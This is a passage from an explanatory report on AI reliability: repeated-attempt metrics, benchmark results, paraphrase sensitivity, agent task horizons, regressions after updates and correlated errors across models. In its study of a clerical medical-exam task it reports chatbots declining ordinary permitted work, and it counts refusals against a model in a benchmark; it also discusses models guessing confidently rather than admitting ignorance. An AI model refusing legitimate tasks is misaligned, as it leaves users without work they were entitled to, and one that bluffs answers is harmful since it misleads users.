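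Asking three times and taking the majority answer removes most of System A's errors but none of System B's. For ten different items drawn at random, each system has a 59.9% chance of getting all ten right.

Most real systems lie somewhere between these two. For any set of items, the average of p^k is at least as large as the k-th power of the average p, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Take two items with success rates of 90% and 100%. Their pass^10 values are 34.9% and 100%, which average 67.4%, while raising their average success rate of 95% to the tenth power gives only 59.9%. For k = 2, the inequality holds because the average of p² equals the square of the average plus the variance of p, which cannot be negative. For larger k, it holds because the curve p^k bends upwards, so the midpoint of a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve.

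Pass^k also has an upper limit, because p^k is never larger than p. At 95% accuracy, pass^10 is therefore between 59.9% and 95%, and only repeated testing can narrow that range.

Testers do not know p and have to estimate it from n runs, of which c succeed. Raising c/n to the k-th power would overestimate pass^k on average, again because of Jensen's inequality. The standard method is to count the ways of choosing k runs from the n and find the share of those choices that contain no failure:

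pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six. If five of the six runs succeeded, five of those choices avoid the failed one, so pass^4 is 33%. The cruder method would have given 48%.

### Sixteen attempts at elementary prompts

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google applied these formulas in Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026. The exam has 136 families of prompts, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without search,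 code or other tools.

The exam's main measure multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family, which gives the probability that all 16 attempts, four at each prompt, succeed. The table shows this probability for six of the models at their highest reasoning settings. The last column shows what it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | One attempt | All four attempts at one prompt | All 16 attempts in a family | 16 successes if every attempt had the same chance |
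|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Small differences on a single attempt become large ones over 16 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on the whole family. Refusals explain a little of the gap. Opus declined to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and counting those as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

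Every model did much better over 16 attempts than the prediction in the last column, so their failures must cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to System B. It solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% all four times, so nearly all its failures fall on about a dozen prompts that it almost never gets right. GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more prompts at least once (98.4%) but was less consistent, so which of the two is better depends on whether the user can try again.

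Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the ability, since at least one of 16 attempts succeeded in almost every family. This test is lenient because success on one prompt counts for the other three as well. Failing the same prompt on all six runs looks much more like an inability, at least with that picture or wording.

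A user who sees a model succeed on one prompt also learns little about whether it will succeed on the next. In 61 to 85% of the families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on all six runs. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the family measure, compared with the 77.4% it would have scored if prompts in the same family failed independently of one another, so a shared skill made only a small difference. The same prompt was often hard for many models. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 failed the same variant.

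### Pictures and reasoning time

Visual mistakes made up nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. The largest group, 31% of all wrong answers, involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. Many errors were small: in 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched together on a ring, were a recurring problem. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the exam, classified the errors by cause, so the shares are approximate, though a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

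The nine best models scored 83 to 97% on families that used only text and 64 to 89% on those with images. A picture in a request is therefore one of the few warning signs a user can see in advance.

Giving models more time to reason mostly made them more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts at both low and high reasoning effort. But its family score rose from 74.3% at low effort to 92.4% at high effort, because it more reliably solved prompts that it had previously solved only some of the time.

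These gains were much larger for text and symbols than for vision. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Object counting improved by an average of 1.9 points across the 18 models. This fits the idea that reasoning catches procedural mistakes, whereas a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

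Higher reasoning effort did not help every model. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored much lower with reasoning turned off. Its family score was 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

### How people did on the same exam

Four people attempted each seed prompt with pen and paper. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, they got 90.8% of the answers right, usually in about a minute. A reviewer attributed all the misses to human slips, such as dropping a letter from a list, rather than unclear prompts. So "elementary" here means a task that most adults can do but a careful person will sometimes get wrong.

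The best models beat people on a single attempt, even though the selection of prompts favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least three of the four people had solved it and at least one model had failed it. They did not test people on repeated attempts. If a person's errors were random and equally likely on every prompt, that person would give 16 correct answers in a row about 21% of the time. People might do better, because someone who has solved a puzzle once can remember the answer.

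People and models had difficulty with different kinds of prompts. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts, at 76%, and most accurate on vision prompts, at 84%. Models averaged 98% on mathematical and algorithmic prompts and 83% on vision prompts. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

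The negative correlation seems to contradict the Dutch word puzzles and the tests on children in the previous section, where people and models tended to do badly on the same things. The way the prompts were selected may explain part of the difference. Every candidate had to make at least one model fail. A plain picture of some keys would be enough in a category where models are weak, but a writer would need a fairly tricky prompt in a category where they are strong, such as logic, and people are also likely to get a tricky prompt wrong. The selection rule could therefore push the correlation below zero even if people and models found similar things hard in ordinary use. The comparison also uses people's results on all 315 candidate seeds but models' results on only the 136 that survived.

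Because of the same rule, the exam can't measure how common such failures are in daily use (see the previous section). The rule favours some current models over others less than one might expect, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the prompts were collected.

Google also has a stake in the results, because it makes seven of the 18 models and one of its older models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. Marking errors matter more here than in an ordinary benchmark, because one wrongly marked attempt can fail a whole family. In an audit, Claude Fable 5.2 rated about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly acceptable, and OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. With only 136 families, the margins of error are wide enough to make GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6.2 Sol uncertain, but not its lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

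### The same question in different words

The variants in Humanity's First Exam often have different answers from the seed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of each question. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, then discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original or that failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. The 13 models they tested included GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 series, which are well behind today's best. They ran each model with randomness turned off, so any difference between its answers to two paraphrases had to come from the wording.

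Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five points, but the results on individual questions were far less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases. In up to 47% of paraphrase sets, at least two wordings led to different results.

A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same while many of its answers change, because the changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After the questions are reworded, it gets ten of those 80 wrong and eight of the other 20 right. The benchmark score falls by only two points, to 78%, but 18 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A user who asked the reworded version of one of those ten questions would get a wrong answer where a colleague who used the original wording had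 got a right one.

Some of the headline instability is less serious than it sounds. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions, but it got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority. Even if those two groups didn't overlap, at most 15.9% of questions could have changed between right and not right. The other changes must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt, which Faghih and colleagues count as different results. Some paraphrases may also have altered the question. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two versions meant the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A few percent of faulty paraphrases could explain part of the fall in average accuracy, which for most models was four to six points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The main findings held up under stricter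 checks.

Models often got at least one wording of a question right after failing another. Faghih and colleagues define the reliability gap as the difference between the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and the share it answers correctly in every wording. It corresponds to the difference between pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of runs. They found that having a model paraphrase a question for itself recovered some of the lost answers. However, a user cannot pick the best of several answers without some way to tell which one is right.

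### When a whole run fails

The failures discussed so far are wrong answers or refusals on single questions. A system can also fail to finish a job, and tests that score only completed answers leave out those failures.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave 12 chatbots a clerical task from medical education, which was to read a 60-question endocrinology exam and list eight details about each question, such as its type, chapter and difficulty. The team at Guangzhou Medical University used the ordinary web versions on free or standard accounts, and ran the same prompt three times on each in late May and early June 2026. A chatbot's answer for a question counted as correct only if all eight details were right.

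On completed runs, the median accuracy was 99.2%. When the team counted failed runs as zero, the median fell to 66.7%.

| Chatbot | Correct items, completed runs only | Correct items, all three runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.7% | Declined to read the file once |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 66.7% | The platform cut it off once |
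| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 33.3% | Declined the task twice |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.6% | 25.6% | Finished every time but shortened the lists of topics |

GLM-5.1 was perfect on two of its three runs, so someone who saw only one run had a two-in-three chance of finding no errors. By contrast, any single run of GPT-5.5 would have shown its poor performance. Qwen 3.7 was also consistently poor, returning only five of the 60 items on every attempt.

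The service around the model caused some of these failures. Zhang, Qu and colleagues found that some runs ended because of a timeout or a limit on the number of steps, which no change to the prompt would have prevented. Whether the model or the service failed matters to developers, but the user is left without a table either way. Developers' benchmarks usually connect to the model directly, so they may never be subject to these limits.

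Three runs are enough to show that failures happen but not how often. Two successes in three runs are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The study also used only one document and one prompt, and the task was office work, so the results don't indicate how well the chatbots would advise a patient.

### Errors along a chain of steps

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by writing code, running programs and reading the results. A single mistake in 100 steps can ruin the final result, whereas a mistake on one of a person's separate requests does not affect the others.

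If a task has s steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds with probability q, the task succeeds with probability q^s. This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

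The systems in the last two rows would score nearly the same on a test of single steps. On tasks of 1,000 steps, one succeeds about a third of the time and the other about nine tenths of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long at the same rate of success. An improvement that barely changes a short-answer benchmark score can therefore make a large difference to what an agent can finish.

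The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If 1% of steps go wrong but the agent repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do harm, the effective error rate is 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 90.5%. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because an early error may make later ones more likely.

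METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), this makes sense partly because agents often seem to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

Counting an agent's steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length because two agents may divide the same task differently. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is likely to complete half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every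 seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organization updates with new results, also gives horizons at 80% success. Agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

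The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. When METR released its results for GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs 80% success would therefore have to give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for GPT-5. The actual figure is lower because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks and can complete some long ones. On METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore a mix of System A and System B, and running the agent again helps only on the tasks with mixed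 results.

Horizons have grown a great deal since GPT-5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated 50% horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of more than three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. That is over seven times GPT-5's 80% horizon and longer than its 50% horizon.

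The newest estimates are also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) increased its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the rest are estimates. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

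Estimates of how long people take to do the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The evidence that agents can handle longer and longer tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

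METR's tasks also differ from much paid work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a time horizon of several hours doesn't guarantee that an agent can do half a day of ordinary office work.

Many users would want a success rate well above 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it reports. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b in the formula is about 0.81, and extending its curve to 99% success gives a rough estimate of half a minute for the task length.

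That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which may be wrong for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in the flat stretch, where a small change in measured success could move it a long way. A user would also gain little reliability by cutting a 20-minute task down to five minutes.

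## Whether more accurate models make the same mistakes

People who use an AI system regularly learn where it tends to fail. If a more accurate model replaces it and makes only mistakes the old one also made, they can still rely on what they learned. But if the new model fails on some requests the old one handled correctly, work that people had stopped checking may now contain mistakes. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases because they average over all questions, so improvements on some questions offset new errors on others.

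### Measuring the overlap

The overlap between two models' errors is the number of questions both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Suppose an old model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 85.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Old model wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

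The new model corrects 20 of the old model's errors and makes 5 new ones, so accuracy rises by 15 points. The two models share 10 errors, so the overlap is 10/(10 + 5 + 20), or 0.29.

Overlap can be low even when few errors are new. If the new model made no new errors, the two models would share all 15 of the new model's errors, but the overlap would still be only 15/30, or 0.50. If their errors were unrelated, the models would share 0.30 × 0.15 × 100 = 4.5 errors on average, for an overlap of about 0.11. An overlap figure is therefore meaningful only when compared with these two values. Users may care more about the share of the old model's successes that became failures, which here is 5/70, or 7%.

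### Small image classifiers

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah, 2026) measures how much mistakes overlap among networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. It covers 90 trained networks of two designs, with five training runs at each size. In the simpler design, accuracy rose from 41.7% for the smallest network to 75.3% for the largest, which had 4.7 million parameters, about 200 times as many.

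The overlap in errors between the smallest and largest networks was 0.35. It would have been about 0.42 if the smallest network had also made every error the largest one made, and 0.21 if their errors were unrelated. When the team retrained the smallest network from a different random starting point, the overlap between the two runs was 0.70.

Alnemari and colleagues conclude that changing a network's size changes which images it gets wrong, not only how many. But most of the difference between their smaller and larger networks comes from errors that only the smaller one made. Their figures imply that the two networks shared errors on about 21.5% of the images. The larger one misclassified 24.7% in total, so roughly 87% of its errors were ones the smaller network also made. It got wrong about 8% of the images that the smaller network got right. By the same arithmetic, retraining the smallest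 network at the same size made it misclassify about a quarter of the images it had previously got right. Chance differences between training runs could therefore account for the larger network's new errors.

The gains were also uneven across classes. Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 52.6% on the five hardest classes and from 78.3% to 94.0% on the five easiest. The hard classes gained more percentage points, but their error rate fell by only about half, compared with almost three quarters for the easy classes. Scaling can therefore seem to favour either group, depending on whether one compares gains in accuracy or relative reductions in error.

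These numbers should not be applied to chatbots, because the networks are thousands of times smaller than large language models, and the study used one set of images and changed only the networks' width. Developers of language models usually also change the training data and the tuning between versions, which creates more ways for a new version to fail at something the old one got right. The same method, including the comparison with retraining, would work for language models, but retraining a leading model several times just for that baseline would be extremely expensive.

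### Requests that stop working after an update

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared openly available language models question by question across six updates. They called a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. Qwen 3 was about four points more accurate on average than its predecessor, Qwen 2.5, but it picked the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 2.5 had correctly picked the blue whale.

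A single answer from each model can mislead, because answers vary from one attempt to the next. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each model 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 did better on 306 questions and worse on 254, in each case by more than random variation would explain. On half of these questions, the number of correct answers changed by at least nine out of ten. The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen 3 was less accurate than Qwen 2.5 in law, and Llama 3.1 was less accurate than Llama 3 in physics, despite being more accurate overall.

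Both studies used models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and no reasoning phase. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) included more recent commercial models. Each model used the same instructions to rate from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human ratings more often than version 3.1 did, but in 5.7% of cases the older version was right and the newer one was wrong.

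Some updates also lowered average agreement with the human ratings. With one set of instructions, updating from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered agreement on one collection of queries from 55.8% to 35.6%. With instructions that broke the judgment into separate questions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A prompt refined for one model may therefore work worse on its successor, even when the successor is more capable. The human ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so some of the lost agreement may come from a change in how strictly the model rates rather than from mistakes.

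Users also depend on behaviour they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that the prompt either stated or left out. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Users who had asked for skimmable text in the prompt would have been less exposed to that change.

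It is hard to predict which requests an update will break. Sheng and Lu found that on multiple-choice questions, these failures, called negative flips, were concentrated where the old model had been least confident. Ranking questions by that confidence predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. On a set of programming tasks, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some flips but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain.

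### Consistent and random failures

Failures can be random, like System A's in the previous section, or fall on the same items every time, like System B's. Several researchers have tried to measure how the proportion of each kind changes as models improve.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, the part that repeats every time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. If a model passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected squared error is 1 − p. It splits into

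1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dividing the variance by the total error gives the random share. For System A, where p is 95% on every item, this share is also 95%, and for System B it is zero.

Hägele and colleagues sampled most questions at least 30 times. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI reasoning models also made more random errors on questions they reasoned about for longer.

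Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent only if a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. On trivia and science questions, other errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total, which makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch by asking the same question again. A detector that looked for disagreement between samples worked well on inconsistent errors but was close to chance, or worse, on self-consistent ones.

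Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are the same. If a model gives five wrong answers and four are identical, that probability is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 60%. Turning reasoning on raised it from 30% to 49% for the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

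Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model got right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. Taking the most common of eight answers corrected about a quarter of the errors on the mathematics problems, with or without reasoning. A user of a reasoning model thus sees fewer mistakes, but those that remain are more likely to recur in the same form.

Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with more random errors, which does not contradict Althoubi's result. They compared questions and attempts on which a model reasoned for different lengths of time, while Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning. The two studies also measured different things, since a model that succeeds only some of the time can still give the same wrong answer whenever it fails.

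### Different models, same wrong answers

A user who switches to another company's model to avoid one model's consistent failures may still see some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

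Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. A regression on the first leaderboard predicted 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that instruction tuning strengthens the trend.

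Part of this increase may come from the questions. As models improve, they stop missing the easy ones, so a larger share of their remaining errors falls on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a doubtful answer key. Strong models could then choose the same wrong answers more often even if they had not become more alike in any other way.

Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, put 100 questions to five leading models of early 2026, in English and Turkish. The models answered 97.7% correctly. On each of the five questions that drew more than one wrong answer, all the wrong answers were the same. One of these questions asked for the smallest human chromosome, and half of the ten responses named chromosome 22, as older teaching did, rather than 21, which has fewer base pairs. The test produced only 23 errors, and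 some came from the same model in both languages, so this is weak evidence about models in general.

Tan, Sun and colleagues found far fewer shared errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Their test was stricter because both models had to repeat the same answer in every sample. The questions also had no fixed list of options, so many more wrong answers were possible. Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger and may have known many of the answers. A second model can therefore still help with open questions, but high agreement on multiple-choice tests is a reason not to treat two matching answers as proof that the answer is correct.

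### Why voting can fail

Taking a vote among models works well if their errors are independent, because the models that are wrong tend to choose different answers while those that are right agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a vote among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If each model had that accuracy and their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

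At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting cannot show which model was right. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received or a court ruling from after their training. For others, the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", but models tended to choose a more specific option.

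The vote still beat the average model by almost ten points. It would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best, but not someone who already used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Averaging numerical estimates runs into the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough estimates of unknown quantities from 15 open models. They split each error into a part that a model repeats every time it sees the question and a part that varies between attempts. If A is the variance of the repeated part across questions, B is the variance between attempts and μ is the model's overall bias, the mean squared error of an average of N answers is

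μ² + A + B/N.

Asking a model more times shrinks only the last term. For a typical model, A made up 90.6% of the variance, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Teams of 30 copies reduced the average error by only 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been unbiased and independent, the teams could have reduced it by 74 to 79%.

Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and no mixture of models did better than the best single model. Letting copies of a model debate cut their disagreement by 93% but did not change the error they shared, so a user would have seen the copies agree more even though they were no more accurate. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and answered with any reasoning mode switched off, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

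### A formula for errors on long, repetitive tasks

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a formula for how the accuracy of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, falls as a task gets longer. The formula covers tasks with one correct result and many similar steps, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list.

The derivation rests on four assumptions:

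- On a given task, the model behaves like a perfect program whose settings are slightly off.
- It produces a wrong symbol when the resulting internal error exceeds a threshold τ.
- The largest internal error in a run can point in q independent directions, and its size in each direction follows a bell curve centred on zero.
- The variance of that bell curve is σ²c², where c is the length of the task.

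Accuracy is then the probability that the squared errors in the q directions add up to less than τ². With r = qσ²/τ² as a measure of noise, this gives

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. Only r and q have to be fitted to the data. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table uses this simpler form to compare two hypothetical models.

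| Task length c | Accuracy when r = 0.0001 | Accuracy when r = 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 98.2% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 98.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 63.2% |

If the noise is cut to a quarter, the same curve applies to tasks twice as long. As tasks get longer, accuracy stays close to 100% at first and then drops quickly. This differs from the earlier formula for chains of independent steps, in which every extra step lowers the chance of success by the same proportion. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula of that kind fitted their data poorly, and argue that errors at different steps of a run are related.

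Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, including multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks. It overestimated how well Gemini 2.5 Flash would do on short lists, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When the prompt made Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula worked. The researchers suspect that Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the first assumption.

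The good fit does not prove that the proposed mechanism is right, because a version in which the variance grows in proportion to c instead of c² fitted about as well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred c² because its values of q were easier to interpret. The formula also predicts only how often a model fails at a given length, not which sums it will get wrong. A model that can run code would avoid most of these errors by writing a short program.

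### In what sense the shape stays the same

The evidence that more accurate models make the same pattern of errors is strongest for long, repetitive tasks. As these tasks get longer, a better model's accuracy can follow nearly the same curve as a weaker model's, but drop at a greater length. The match is exact only if q stays the same, and q varies with the model and the prompt.

Updates to language models regularly break some requests that used to work, so a better model does not fail only where its predecessor did. Old failures plausibly still help to predict new ones, though. In the image study, the largest network failed on about 37% of the images that the smallest network got wrong, but on only about 8% of those that the smallest got right. Users therefore have good reason to stay cautious where the old model failed, and also to retest the work they had stopped checking.

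On easier questions, consistent failures make up a greater share of the errors that remain in larger models, and random failures a smaller one. Errors also don't shrink by the same proportion at every level of difficulty, as the earlier comparisons of GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4 and of reasoning with no reasoning showed.

Evidence from multiple-choice tests suggests that more accurate models more often choose the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies. Someone who switches from one company's leading model to another's may therefore find that their mistakes differ less than expected.

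## Why models answer when they do not know

Models that lack an answer often give a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. If they declined to answer, the user would know to look elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found that models declined less often as developers scaled them up and tuned them. One explanation is that the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for declining.

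### When guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a probability p of being right, it earns p points on average by answering and zero by declining, so answering is the better choice whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. If it guesses September 10 instead of saying "I don't know", it has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

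A penalty for errors changes the choice. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a threshold t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses an average of 0.2 points (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). At exactly 75%, answering and declining are worth the same on average. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

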